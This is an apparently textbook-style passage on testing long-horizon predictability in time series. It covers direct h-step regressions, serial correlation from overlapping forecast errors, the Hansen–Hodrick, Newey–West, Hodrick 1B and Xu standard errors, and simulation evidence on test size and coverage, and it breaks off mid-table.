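### A separate regression at each horizon

In their 2006 paper, Dufour and colleagues avoid the products by using the direct method. They regress y(t+h) on the latest p values of every series in the system, separately for each h. In the three-variable example, the regression of y(t+2) on y(t), z(t) and x(t) has a true coefficient of 0.2 on x(t), and the two-step null is that this coefficient is zero. With p lags, the null sets p coefficients to zero. These restrictions are linear, and the variance of the estimates does not vanish when both links are absent, because the outcome still contains u(t+2). For stationary series, the Wald statistic has the usual chi-square distribution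 with p degrees of freedom in large samples.

The errors of these regressions are correlated across dates, so the test needs a HAC standard error, which the next section explains. If the series may have unit roots (shocks that never die out), the regression also needs an extra lag. The regressions are also inefficient, because each one does not use what the one-step model implies about its coefficients. Dufour and Wang (2024), in *Simple robust two-stage estimation and inference for generalized impulse responses*, recover some of that information by using the residuals of the one-step VAR as instruments in the h-step regression. This also removes the need for HAC standard errors if the VAR errors are two-sided mean independent. With this method, they find that economic uncertainty helps to predict economic activity one to three months ahead and again at about 30 months.

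### What the test found in US data

The 2006 application uses 384 monthly observations, from January 1965 to December 1996, on four US series: nonborrowed reserves (bank reserves not borrowed from the central bank), the federal funds rate (the overnight interest rate between banks), the price level and real GDP. The monthly figures for GDP and its price index are estimated from quarterly data. Dufour and colleagues take growth rates and fit a VAR with 16 lags, so the bound on the number of horizons is 2 × 16 + 1 = 33.

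They found that the chi-square approximation was very poor in a system of this size. When they replaced the data with independent random numbers, a nominal 5 percent test rejected the null 27 percent of the time at one month and 64 percent at twelve months. They therefore used a bootstrap, simulating 999 artificial samples from the fitted model with the null imposed and counting how often the test statistic from an artificial sample was at least as large as the one from the real data. In their simulations, the bootstrap test rejected between 3.8 and 6.5 percent of the time.

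The correction affects the results. At one month, the statistic for the funds rate as a predictor of GDP growth is 26.34, just above the chi-square critical value of 26.30, but the bootstrap p-value is 0.26, far from a rejection.

With bootstrap p-values, the funds rate does not significantly predict GDP growth one or two months ahead. It does at horizons of three to 20 months, at the 5 percent level for seven to 18 months and at the 10 percent level for the rest. Dufour and colleagues suggest that investment responds to interest rates with a delay. GDP growth predicts the funds rate one to five months ahead at the 5 percent level. Reserves predict the funds rate only one month ahead, and do not predict GDP growth at any of the 24 reported horizons.

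With 12 pairs of series at 24 horizons, there are 288 tests, so we would expect about 14 rejections at the 5 percent level by chance if every null were true. There are 21, and 12 of them are for the funds rate as a predictor of GDP growth. Neighbouring horizons share most of their data, so the count is only a rough guide. Still, the funds-rate result has p-values as low as 0.001 and is much stronger than the rest.

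Hill, working from an earlier version of the paper, argues that the result contradicts the study's own one-month tests. The funds rate does not significantly predict reserves (p = 0.39), prices (0.10) or GDP (0.26) one month ahead. If it truly predicted none of them, it could not predict GDP at any horizon. But the one-month tests may have missed a link, since each equation has 65 coefficients and fewer than 400 observations, and the p-value for prices is close to the 10 percent level. Hill's objection does expose a weakness of the method, because separate regressions can give inconsistent results at different horizons.

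His alternative tests the links of the chain in sequence. Once a researcher has established that x predicts z, the product of the two links is zero only if z does not predict y, which is again a linear restriction. When z is a single series, this works at every horizon. Hill applies the procedure to US money growth, which Friedman and Kuttner had found did not help predict output one month ahead. He confirms their one-month result with data up to 2003, but in most of his models money growth does predict output from two months ahead, through interest rates. Some of the estimates with recent data, however, suggest that money does not predict output at any horizon.

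## Why are h-step errors correlated, and how do tests correct for it?

When a forecaster predicts the year ahead every month, each outcome shares eleven of its twelve months with the next. A surprise in any shared month affects both forecast errors, so twelve such errors contain much less information than twelve independent ones. Ordinary standard errors don't account for this correlation and are usually too small. The regressions that Dufour, Pelletier and Renault ran at each horizon therefore needed HAC standard errors, which allow for changing variance and for correlation across dates.

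### Where the correlation comes from

Suppose that nothing predicts y, so y(t) = mu + u(t), where the errors are uncorrelated with variance sigma². The sum of the next h values is then h times mu plus the error

w(t) = u(t+1) + u(t+2) + … + u(t+h)

Such a series is a moving average of order h − 1, or MA(h−1), meaning a weighted sum of the latest one-step error and the h − 1 before it. Here all the weights are one. The error from k periods earlier, w(t−k), has h − k of these terms in common with w(t) if k is less than h, and none otherwise. Therefore

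Cov[w(t), w(t−k)] = (h − k) sigma² for k < h, and 0 for k ≥ h

The variance of w(t) is h sigma², so the correlation at lag k is 1 − k/h for k up to h. For sums of ten, it is 0.9 at the first lag, 0.8 at the second and zero from the tenth onwards. Nelson and Kim (1990), in *Predictable Stock Returns*, also give 0.9 for ten-year returns observed every year when the one-year returns are random.

The overlap also makes useless predictors look good. In simulated samples of 116 years in which returns were unpredictable, Nelson and Kim regressed returns on an unrelated random walk. The random walk explained an average of 0.9 percent of the variance of one-year returns but 7.7 percent for ten-year returns, and in one sample out of twenty it explained more than 27 percent.

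When the target is a single value, the errors overlap only if y is predictable. In the AR(1) example, the two-step error is a u(t+1) + u(t+2) and the next one is a u(t+2) + u(t+3). They share u(t+2), and their correlation is a/(1 + a²), or 0.49 if a is 0.8. In a VAR too, the h-step error is a weighted sum of the one-step errors from h dates, and the weights measure how strongly each shock still affects the series at t+h. If nothing predicts y, shocks have no effect on it in later periods, so the error in predicting y(t+h) is just u(t+h) and neighbouring errors are uncorrelated at any horizon.

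### How far the correlation reaches

A test depends on the scores, which here are the products x(t)w(t), with x measured from its average. We need to know at which lags the scores are correlated.

Assume that the one-step errors are martingale differences relative to I(t), which contains the histories of x and y. By iterated expectations, w(t) has an expected value of zero given I(t). Now take a score from k periods earlier, where k is at least h. The last error in w(t−k) has the date t − k + h, which is no later than t, so I(t) already contains w(t−k). Hence

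E[x(t)w(t) x(t−k)w(t−k)] = E[ x(t)x(t−k)w(t−k) E[w(t) | I(t)] ] = 0

The covariances of the scores are therefore zero at lag h and beyond. The proof holds even if the variance of the errors changes over time, and it applies to any h-step error that has mean zero given I(t) and is known given I(t+h).

White noise does not guarantee this result. In the earlier coin-toss example, where u(t) = g(t)x(t−1) and g is an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5, w(t) is still an MA(h−1). But the score is g(t+1) plus terms with unmatched coin tosses that average out, so its covariance at lag k is 0.5^k times the variance of g. This is nonzero at every lag, so a correction that stops at lag h − 1 omits the covariances at longer lags.

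Dufour and colleagues appear to swap these conditions in a footnote. They say that under martingale differences the variance of the score is the variance of the error times that of the regressor, and that under i.i.d. errors the covariances vanish from lag h onward. By the argument above, martingale differences are enough for the covariances to vanish. The product formula needs a further condition, such as a constant variance given the past.

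The product formula fails, for example, when y(t) = u(t) is regressed on its own previous value, where u is the symmetric GARCH process of the earlier section with omega = 0.7, alpha = 0.3, gamma = 0 and normal e(t). The regressor and the error both have variance 1, so the formula gives 1 for the variance of the score. The true value is about 1.82, because large errors tend to follow large values of the regressor. The mistake does not affect the paper's results, because the paper assumes i.i.d. errors, which ensures both properties.

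### How much the correlation matters

Return to the null that nothing predicts y, and suppose that the errors also have a constant variance sigma² given the past. The covariance between x(t)w(t) and x(t−j)w(t−j) then comes only from the h − j errors that the two sums share. Each of them contributes sigma² E[x(t)x(t−j)], which is sigma² rho^j Var[x]. Adding the variance of the score and twice all its covariances, and dividing by the squared variance of x, gives the sampling variance of the slope in a large sample of n observations:

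Var[estimated slope] ≈ sigma² / (n Var[x]) × [h + 2 × sum over j from 1 to h−1 of (h − j) rho^j]

The uncorrected least-squares formula counts the larger variance of w(t) but ignores the covariances, so it has h in place of the square bracket. At rho = 0.5 and h = 4, the bracket is

4 + 2 × (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.125) = 8.25

The uncorrected formula gives 4, so the t-statistic is too large by a factor of √(8.25/4), or 1.44. A test with an intended size of 5 percent then rejects a true null about 17 percent of the time.

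| h | rho | Correct factor | Uncorrected factor | Rejection rate without correction | Factor with non-overlapping data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 8.25 | 4 | 17% | 16 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 15.0 | 4 | 31% | 16 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 32.0 | 12 | 23% | 144 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 118.7 | 12 | 53% | 144 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 176 | 60 | 25% | 3,600 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 1,615 | 60 | 71% | 3,600 |

*Large-sample values for the slope of the sum of the next h values, under the null and with constant variance*

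The persistence of the predictor matters as much as the overlap. If rho is zero, every covariance term disappears and the uncorrected formula is right, even though the errors are still strongly correlated. As rho approaches one, the factor approaches h². The uncorrected t-statistic is then about √h times too large, so some researchers divide it by √h, a remedy discussed in a later section.

### Discarding the overlap

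The simplest remedy is to keep only every h-th observation. The outcomes then share no periods, so under the null a one-step standard error is enough. Hodrick (1992), in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns*, describes how Fama and French did this in their study of US stock returns, which reduced their 720 monthly observations to 240 for quarterly returns and 60 for annual ones. This would have left too few observations for horizons of two to four years, so they used overlapping annual observations and adjusted the standard errors.

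The last column of the table shows the factor when only every h-th observation is kept. This leaves n/h observations, each with an error variance of h sigma², so the factor is h². At rho = 0.5 and h = 12, this is 4.5 times the factor with all the data, so a researcher would need a sample 4.5 times as long for the same precision. The increase is smaller with a persistent predictor. At rho = 0.95 it is about 21 percent for h = 12 and 7 percent for h = 4, because a predictor that changes little from month to month adds little new information between the dates that are kept.

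Hansen and Hodrick (1980) proved in *Forward Exchange Rates as Optimal Predictors of Future Spot Rates* that, in large samples, using all the data is better than sampling at longer intervals. *Risk Averse Speculation in the Forward Foreign Exchange Market* (Hansen and Hodrick, 1983) uses 512 twice-weekly observations to test whether one-month forward exchange rates predict the rates that follow. Its forecast errors are moving averages of order eight. Craig Hakkio pointed out in a published comment that the sample contains only 59 non-overlapping observations, and that nobody knew how the procedure behaves in small samples.

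Another textbook remedy for correlated errors is generalized least squares (GLS), which transforms the data to make the errors uncorrelated and then runs the regression. Hansen and Hodrick warn that GLS gives inconsistent estimates in this setting. The transformation combines observations from different dates, so the new error can include w(t) while the new regressor includes x(t+1). But w(t) contains u(t+1), which may be correlated with x(t+1), as returns are with the dividend-price ratio. Ordinary least squares avoids this problem because it pairs w(t) only with x(t).

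### Estimating the correlation

The 1980 method therefore keeps the least-squares slope and changes only its standard error. A researcher runs the overlapping regression and multiplies each residual by the predictor to get an estimated score. Let C(j) be the average product of estimated scores j periods apart. The estimated variance of the scores' sum, per observation, is

V = C(0) + 2 [C(1) + C(2) + … + C(h−1)]

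The standard error of the slope is √(V/n) divided by the average of x². The sum in V stops at lag h − 1 because later covariances are zero. The original formula assumed that variances and covariances are constant given the past. The version above, which the 1983 paper also uses, drops that assumption and is now what most researchers mean by a Hansen–Hodrick standard error.

The estimate V can be negative, in which case the standard error does not exist. At h = 2, V is C(0) + 2C(1), which is negative whenever the estimated first autocorrelation of the scores is below −0.5. Sampling error can push the estimate that low, even though the true first autocorrelation of an MA(1) is never below −0.5. With several predictors, the estimated covariance matrix can fail to be positive definite, meaning that some combination of the slopes has an estimated variance of zero or less. Hodrick had to discard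 23 of 2,000 simulated samples for this reason, mostly at a horizon of 48 months.

Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, ruled out negative variances by giving less weight to longer lags. If J is the longest lag included, their estimate is

V = C(0) + 2 × sum over j from 1 to J of [1 − j/(J + 1)] C(j)

With J = 3, the weights are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. This estimate is never negative, but at a fixed J it is too small when the covariances are positive. At rho = 0.5 and h = 4, weighting the true covariances this way gives a factor of 6.8 instead of 8.25. At rho = 0.95 and h = 12, with J = 11, it gives 83 instead of 119, so the test rejects a true null about 10 percent of the time even if the researcher knows every covariance exactly.

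In theory, the shortfall disappears as the sample grows, because J grows with it and every weight approaches one. One common rule, however, sets J to 4 × (n/100)^(2/9), rounded down, which is 4 for both 100 and 250 observations. At a horizon of 12 months, that omits seven of the lags at which the errors overlap. A larger J reduces the shortfall, but the researcher then has to estimate more covariances from the same data.

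Those estimates are also biased. Least squares chooses the slope that makes the estimated scores add up to exactly zero. The square of their sum is then zero too, and multiplying out that square gives

C(0) + 2 [C(1) + C(2) + … + C(n−1)] = 0

If the researcher included every lag with full weight, the estimated variance would be zero whatever the true variance. With fewer lags the bias is smaller, but it grows as h becomes a larger fraction of the sample size.

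### Regrouping the sum by one-step error

Under the null, there is a way to avoid estimating covariances. Take h = 2 and three overlapping outcomes. The scores add up to

x(1)[u(2) + u(3)] + x(2)[u(3) + u(4)] + x(3)[u(4) + u(5)]

Neighbouring terms share an error, which makes them correlated. Now collect everything that multiplies the same error:

x(1)u(2) + [x(1) + x(2)]u(3) + [x(2) + x(3)]u(4) + x(3)u(5)

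The total is the same, but each error now appears only once, multiplied by predictor values from earlier dates. A typical term is [x(t) + x(t−1)]u(t+1). The bracketed sum belongs to I(t), so if u is a martingale difference, the term is too, and it is uncorrelated with every other term. The variance of the total is therefore the sum of the terms' variances. In a long sample, the incomplete terms at the two ends have little effect.

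With constant variance, the typical term has variance sigma² Var[x(t) + x(t−1)], which equals sigma² Var[x] (2 + 2 rho). The factor 2 + 2 rho matches the earlier formula at h = 2. For longer horizons, the factor is likewise the variance of the sum of h successive predictor values, divided by Var[x]. It rises with rho because successive values of a persistent predictor seldom offset each other.

Hodrick used this idea to derive a standard error he labels 1B. His label 1A refers to the Hansen–Hodrick standard error that allows for changing variance. He credits Lars Hansen with the suggestion and describes 1B as an extension of work by Richardson and Smith, who assumed constant variance. His derivation replaces the expected value of each product with that of an earlier product whose dates are the same distance apart, which is valid if the series are stationary.

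To calculate 1B, a researcher estimates u(t+1) by subtracting the average of y from each one-period value. This imposes the null because it treats the expected value of y as constant. The researcher then multiplies each estimated error by the sum of the latest h predictor values, x(t) + x(t−1) + … + x(t−h+1). The average of the squared products replaces V in the standard error of the overlapping slope. An average of squares can't be negative, and this calculation doesn't require estimating any autocovariances.

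A researcher can also test for long-horizon predictability by regressing the one-period return, y(t+1), on the sum of the latest h values of the predictor x. For stationary series, the covariance between these two equals the covariance between x(t) and the sum of the next h values of y, because both add up the covariances at gaps of one to h periods. Hodrick adapted this test from work by Jegadeesh on past returns. Under the null the error is just u(t+1), so a standard error that allows for changing variance is enough.

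The slope of the summed-predictor regression differs from the long-horizon slope, however, because it divides the same covariance by the variance of the summed predictor instead of the variance of x. With beta = 0.02, rho = 0.95 and h = 12, the summed-predictor slope is about 0.0015 and the long-horizon slope is 0.184.

Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations*, transform the predictor x so that regressing one-period returns on it gives the same slope as the long-horizon regression. For each one-period return, they sum the values of x whose h-period outcomes include that return to get a total, X. They then multiply every X by the ratio of the sum of squares of x to the sum of squares of X, and regress one-period returns on the result.

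Suppose h = 2, the predictor values are 1, 2 and −1, the four one-period returns are 1, 2, 0 and −1, and the regression has no constant. The two-period returns are then 3, 2 and −1. Their products with the predictor sum to 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the squared predictor values sum to 6, so the overlapping slope is 8/6, or 1.33. The totals X are 1, 3, 1 and −1, and their squares sum to 12. Rescaling the totals by 6/12 gives 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The products of these values with the four returns sum to 4, and their squares sum to 3, so the slope is again 1.33.

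The transformed regression always gives the same slopes as the overlapping one, with one predictor or several, but its errors no longer overlap. Researchers can therefore use ordinary standard errors, or Newey–West ones if they suspect other correlation. The choice of regression can change the conclusion. When Britten-Jones and colleagues regressed ten-year real returns on the S&P 500 on the previous ten-year return, using data from 1871 to 2008, the slope was −0.30. Its t-statistic was −2.70 with Newey–West standard errors in the overlapping regression but −1.37 in the transformed one. A Hansen–Hodrick t-statistic couldn't be computed because the estimated covariance matrix was not positive definite.

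### How often the tests reject a true null

Hodrick compared the methods on 2,000 artificial samples in which returns were unpredictable but the dividend yield and the changing variance of returns resembled US data. He modeled the simulated regressions on his actual ones, which use 708 months at the one-month horizon and 661 at the four-year horizon. He reports the value that the t-statistic exceeded in 5 percent of the samples, rather than rejection rates. Under the normal distribution, this value is 1.645 for a one-sided test.

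| Horizon in months | Hansen–Hodrick (1A) | Hodrick (1B) | Summed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 12 | 2.28 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 24 | 2.68 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| 36 | 3.25 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| 48 | 3.83 | 1.92 | 1.96 |

*Simulated 5 percent critical values in Hodrick's experiments; nominal value 1.645*

The values for 1A double as the horizon lengthens, while the other two columns hardly change. All three are above 1.645 even at one month, where there is no overlap. This excess comes mainly from the persistence of the dividend yield, and regrouping does not remove it.

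In *Stock Return Predictability*, Ang and Bekaert measured rejection rates using 10,000 samples simulated from a model of stock prices with constant expected excess returns (returns minus the risk-free interest rate). They regressed these returns on the log dividend yield. The three sample lengths match their data for 1975–2001, 1952–2001 and 1935–2001.

| Quarters in sample | Horizon in quarters | Newey–West | Hansen–Hodrick | Hodrick (1B) |
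|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 1 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 104 | 4 | 13.2% | 10.4% | 4.4% |
| 104 | 20 | 33.8% | 37.3% | 4.7% |
| 200 | 1 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 200 | 4 | 11.2% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 22.6% | 23.0% | 4.3% |
| 267 | 1 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 267 | 4 | 10.0% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 267 | 20 | 18.8% | 18.6% | 3.9% |

*How often a test with an intended size of 5 percent rejected a true null in Ang and Bekaert's simulations*

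With 26 years of data and a five-year horizon, the two standard methods falsely find predictability in about a third of samples. More data helps only slowly, and with 67 years they still reject nearly four times as often as they should. Ang and Bekaert attribute this to the downward bias in the estimated autocorrelations and, for Newey–West, also to the declining weights. They used one more lag than the horizon, which rules out too short a lag length as the cause.

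The rejection rate with standard error 1B stays close to 5 percent throughout. When the short-term interest rate is added to the dividend yield as a predictor, the worst rejection rate is 7 percent, at the one-quarter horizon.

Joint tests across several horizons are less reliable. Hodrick tested five horizons together using 1B. The nominal 5 percent critical value is 11.1, but in his simulations the correct value was 18.0. He could not run the same test with 1A on the real data because the covariance matrix was not positive definite.

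The two studies reach different conclusions about US stocks. Using data from 1929 to 1987, Hodrick obtained t-statistics of 4.61 with 1A and 2.94 with 1B at the four-year horizon. Both exceed their simulated critical values, so he still found evidence of predictability. Using data up to 2001, Ang and Bekaert found that the evidence of predictability at long horizons disappears with 1B. Their sample includes the 1990s, and they note that other researchers had already found the dividend yield's predictive power to be fragile when that decade is included.

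A well-sized test can still miss real predictability. In one of Ang and Bekaert's models, the dividend yield predicts returns about as strongly as in their data. At the five-year horizon, tests based on 1B detected this predictability in only 12 percent of samples of 104 quarters and 39 percent of samples of 267 quarters, after adjustment for small errors in size. Hodrick found higher power in artificial data that he modelled on the stronger evidence of predictability since 1952. With simulated critical values, his four-year test missed the predictability 13.9 percent of the time with 1B and 14.7 percent with 1A, so on this evidence imposing the null does not reduce power.

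### What imposing the null costs

Standard error 1B measures how much the estimated slope would vary if returns were unpredictable, so it can be used to test that hypothesis but not to construct a valid confidence interval. A 95 percent confidence interval contains all the slopes that a 5 percent test would not reject, so to decide whether it contains 0.3, we need to know how much the estimate varies when the true slope is 0.3. The h-step error then also contains the predictor's own shocks, and the simple regrouping no longer applies. Hodrick used a VAR instead when he wanted to measure the long-horizon slope and its uncertainty.

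The transformed regression includes the slope when it estimates the errors, so it produces a confidence interval, but the interval is accurate only when the true slope is near its null value. Britten-Jones and colleagues simulated 50,000 samples of 100 observations, with a horizon of 12 and a predictor with rho = 0.8, and counted how often a 95 percent interval contained the true slope.

| Simulated returns | Overlapping, Hansen–Hodrick | Overlapping, Newey–West | Transformed, no correction for correlation | Transformed, Newey–West |
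|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable, constant variance | 75.9% | 78.1% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Unpredictable, changing variance | 74.3% | 75.6% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| Predictable from x | 72.8% | 72.7% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| Predictable, but from a variable other than x | 74.4% | 77.2% | 80.6% | 82.8% |

*Share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contain the true slope; all four methods allow for changing variance*

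The transformation helps in every row, but when returns are predictable the intervals still exclude the true slope about 17 to 19 percent of the time. The horizon is long for such a small sample, and the predictor in the last two rows explains 20 percent of the variance of one-period returns, far more than is usual for stocks. With 250 observations and a horizon of 3, coverage of the uncorrected transformed interval is nearly exact in the third row, at 94.4 percent, but only 84.9 percent in the fourth.

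In the fourth row the true slope on x is zero, yet a 5 percent test would reject that null almost 20 percent of the time. 1B relies on the no-predictability null, which is stronger than the claim that x does not predict the series.

To see why an omitted variable causes trouble, suppose that

y(t+1) = mu + delta z(t) + e(t+1)

where z is an AR(1) with coefficient phi, e is i.i.d. and both are independent of x. A regression of h-period returns on x alone has the error

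w(t) = [e(t+1) + … + e(t+h)] + delta [z(t) + … + z(t+h−1)]

The first bracket is still a moving average that ends at lag h − 1. The second is correlated with its own past values at every lag because z is persistent. The autocorrelation of the h-step errors therefore doesn't stop at any fixed lag, and neither does that of the scores if x is also persistent. Hodrick acknowledges that 1A and 1B both fail in this case.

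Even a weak omitted variable can make the test reject a true null too often. Suppose z explains 2 percent of the variance of monthly returns, about as much as Hodrick's three predictors together explain over 1927–1987, and rho and phi are both 0.95. At h = 12, the correct variance factor is 171. In large samples, 1B gives 119, and a test using it rejects the true null for x about 10 percent of the time. Hansen–Hodrick gives 153, and the rejection rate is about 6 percent. Hansen–Hodrick is more accurate here because the covariances up to lag 11 include part of the effect of z, although in small samples it has the biases described above.

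If z is added to the regression, the error contains only the values of e and the shocks to z that arrive after date t. Its correlation therefore ends at lag h − 1, and Hansen–Hodrick is again valid in large samples. Standard error 1B is still invalid because it treats the whole deviation of y from its average as unpredictable. If z is unknown or unavailable, a researcher can allow for correlation at further lags. Hodrick did this in the summed-predictor regression by adding Newey–West weights over 12 lags. At the four-year horizon, the t-statistic fell slightly from 2.75 to 2.71, while its simulated critical value rose from 1.96 to 2.09.

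## When can the serial correlation be ignored?

Researchers can often ignore the serial correlation once they add one more lag to the direct regression. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller proved that heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors, which allow for changing variance but not for correlation across dates, are then enough at a wide range of horizons. The extra lag removes the serial correlation from the scores, which the test depends on, although the h-step errors remain as correlated as before.

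Their result concerns local projections, the direct h-step regressions macroeconomists use to trace how a series responds to a shock. It also applies to tests of h-step predictability, because they use the same kind of regression.

### What the extra lag does

Return to the AR(1) with mean zero, y(t) = rho y(t−1) + u(t), whose two-step equation is

y(t+2) = rho² y(t) + w(t), with w(t) = rho u(t+1) + u(t+2)

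The score in the usual direct regression is y(t)w(t). The overlap makes neighbouring scores correlated. If the errors are i.i.d., the correlation is rho²/(1 + rho²), which is 0.47 when rho is 0.95.

If we add y(t−1) as a second regressor, its true coefficient is zero because y(t) already contains all of its useful information. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the least-squares slope on y(t) in the longer regression equals the slope on the part of y(t) that y(t−1) cannot explain, which in a large sample is u(t). *Local Projections or Vector Autoregressions* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2026) describes every local projection in this way, as estimating the response to a "shock", meaning the part of the tested variable that the controls do not explain.

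With lag augmentation, the score becomes u(t)w(t). If the model has p lags, the direct regression needs the latest p values of the series, and augmentation adds the value before those.

To check the new scores for correlation, multiply two neighbours:

u(t)[rho u(t+1) + u(t+2)] × u(t+1)[rho u(t+2) + u(t+3)]

This gives four terms. In three of them the latest error appears only to the first power, so they average to zero if the errors are martingale differences. The fourth contains u(t+2) squared, and the covariance is therefore

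rho E[u(t) u(t+1) u(t+2)²]

Under two-sided mean independence this is zero too, since u(t) has an expected value of zero given the other two errors.

The argument extends to any horizon if we read the sample backwards. Given all the errors after date t, w(t) is known and u(t) has an expected value of zero, so the score u(t)w(t) also has an expected value of zero. The scores are martingale differences in reverse time, so no two are correlated. Xu points out that the 2021 proof relies on this reversal, which is why it needs errors that are unpredictable from future errors as well as past ones.

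### When the scores are still correlated

Volatility that clusters is not a problem in itself. The symmetric GARCH errors of an earlier section satisfy two-sided mean independence, and Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller allow for them. The difficulty arises when the sign of a shock affects later variance, as in the other example from that section, where e(t) is symmetric and the variance of u(t) given the past is

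s(t) = omega + alpha (u(t−1) − c)²

To find E[u(t)u(t+1)u(t+2)²], replace u(t+2)² by its expected value given the errors up to date t+1, which is omega + alpha (u(t+1) − c)². After multiplying out, symmetry removes every term except the one linear in u(t+1), which leaves

−2 alpha c E[u(t) u(t+1)²]

The earlier section found that E[u(t)u(t+1)²] is −2 alpha c sigma², where sigma² is the variance of u(t). The covariance between neighbouring scores is therefore

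4 alpha² c² sigma² rho

It has the same sign as rho, whatever the sign of c. For a persistent series it is positive, so a formula that omits it gives standard errors that are too small.

With omega = 0.4, alpha = 0.3, c = 1 and rho = 0.95, the covariance is 0.34. If e(t) is normal, the variance of each score is 3.42, so the correlation is 0.10. The robust formula then understates the variance of the sum by 17 percent, and a test with an intended size of 5 percent rejects about 7 percent of the time. At 12 steps the formula understates the variance by only 6 percent, because more of the score's variance comes from distant errors that the asymmetry hardly affects. These distortions are small compared with those in the previous section, but they do not shrink as the sample grows.

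Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller remark that white noise errors are not enough for their result. For example, the earlier series u(t) = e(t) + b e(t−1)e(t−2) is uncorrelated, but at h = 2 the augmented scores two periods apart have a covariance of 2b² rho. A Hansen–Hodrick correction would also omit this covariance, because it includes only one lag at that horizon.

### Grouping the scores by one-step error

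In *Local Projection Based Inference under General Conditions*, Xu removes the need for two-sided mean independence by rearranging the sum of the scores. The idea is the one behind Hodrick's standard error 1B: collect everything that multiplies the same one-step error. At h = 2, the terms u(t)[rho u(t+1) + u(t+2)] become

[rho u(t−1) + u(t−2)] u(t)

apart from incomplete terms at the two ends of the sample. As with 1B, each regrouped term is a martingale difference whenever u(t) is, so only the variances of the terms matter. A typical one is

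rho² E[u(t−1)²u(t)²] + E[u(t−2)²u(t)²] + 2 rho E[u(t−2)u(t−1)u(t)²]

The first two terms are the variance of an original score. The third term is twice the covariance calculated above, which the robust formula leaves out and the regrouped formula includes.

For a general horizon, let q(t) be the residual from regressing the tested variable on the controls, r(t) the residual of the h-step regression, and û(t) the residual of the one-step model. The robust formula estimates the variance of the slope as

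sum of q(t)² r(t)² / [sum of q(t)²]²

Xu's formula has the same denominator but replaces the numerator with the sum of m(t)², where

m(t) = [b(h−1) q(t−1) + b(h−2) q(t−2) + … + b(0) q(t−h)] û(t)

Here b(j) is the estimated effect of a shock on the series j periods later, with b(0) = 1. In the AR(1), b(j) = rho^j. Either the direct regressions at shorter horizons or an iterated model can supply these estimates. If the outcome is a sum of h values, each b(j) becomes the running total b(0) + … + b(j). With several series, each term uses the effects of all their shocks on the outcome.

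Both formulas add up squares, so they share 1B's practical advantages over the Hansen–Hodrick and Newey–West methods.

Xu also gives a condition under which the robust formula remains valid:

E[u(t−i) u(t−j) u(t)²] = 0 whenever i > j > 0

The product of two errors from different past dates must not help predict the size of the next error. For martingale differences, this expectation is a fourth-order cumulant, which measures how four variables move together beyond what their pairwise correlations imply. At h = 2, only the expectation in the covariance above matters.

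The condition is weaker than two-sided mean independence. The earlier errors u(t) = e(t)e(t−1), with skewed e, violate the latter, but their augmented scores are uncorrelated. If we change the series slightly, to u(t) = e(t)|e(t−1)|, the covariance at h = 2 becomes

rho E[|e|] E[e|e|] E[e³]

which is generally not zero when e is skewed. Xu regards this second series as a simplified version of what happens when a GARCH model has skewed shocks, and cites several studies that find skewness in economic and financial data. He therefore objects to calling the robust formula "heteroskedasticity-consistent" beyond one step. The condition can be checked in practice by estimating the autocorrelations of the scores.

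Regrouping can also make the extra lag unnecessary. Without that lag, q(t) combines current and past errors instead of being u(t) alone, so the original scores are correlated even if the errors are i.i.d. The regrouped terms still multiply û(t) by something already known, and they remain uncorrelated. If the true number of lags is known, Xu's formula needs no extra lag as long as the regression includes at least one lagged control. If the series is also stationary and the true model has one lag, the formula doesn't need the lagged control either.

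### Models with infinitely many lags

The argument so far assumes that a finite number of lags recovers the one-step errors. Many series do not satisfy this. If y(t) = u(t) + 0.5 u(t−1), solving for u(t) gives

u(t) = y(t) − 0.5 y(t−1) + 0.25 y(t−2) − …

and the weights halve at each lag without ever reaching zero. After 12 lags they are down to 0.0002, so a long regression comes very close.

Xu extends both formulas to such models by letting the number of lags p grow with the sample size n. It must grow fast enough for the omitted coefficients to become negligible, but slowly enough that p²/n goes to zero at a fixed horizon. Once p is large, adding another lag makes little difference because its coefficient is close to zero. The theory gives no single best p, but Xu suggests trying values from one year of lags (12 for monthly data, four for quarterly) to about two years.

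Adding lags also reduces the iterated estimate's advantage in precision. In a model with few lags, the iterated estimate is more precise because it derives the slopes at every horizon from the same few coefficients. Xu proves that, for a stationary series whose errors have constant variance given the past, the direct and iterated estimates at a given horizon become equally precise in large samples as p grows. In the short samples typical of macroeconomics, however, Montiel Olea and colleagues find that local projections still have much larger variance than vector autoregressions with few lags.

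### Coverage and length in simulations

To test the formulas on realistic samples, Xu simulated 10,000 samples of 240 months from a one-lag VAR fitted to data on the world oil market. The three series are the growth of oil production, an index of global economic activity and the real price of oil, and their first autocorrelations in the data are −0.09, 0.97 and 0.98. The table gives the response of the oil price to a shock in each series, so the tested variable becomes more persistent from the first group of rows to the last.

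| Shock to | Months ahead | Robust formula, no extra lag | Robust formula, one extra lag | Xu's formula, one extra lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil production | 1 | 89.2% (0.017) | 88.0% (0.017) | 88.0% (0.017) |
| Oil production | 12 | 91.4% (0.050) | 88.5% (0.051) | 88.2% (0.049) |
| Oil production | 24 | 92.2% (0.064) | 88.8% (0.064) | 88.5% (0.061) |
| Oil production | 60 | 91.4% (0.077) | 89.2% (0.078) | 87.5% (0.071) |
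| Global activity | 1 | 83.4% (0.0009) | 89.1% (0.0034) | 89.1% (0.0034) |
| Global activity | 12 | 31.8% (0.0027) | 84.4% (0.0102) | 87.0% (0.0107) |
| Global activity | 24 | 24.2% (0.0034) | 77.3% (0.0131) | 80.9% (0.0143) |
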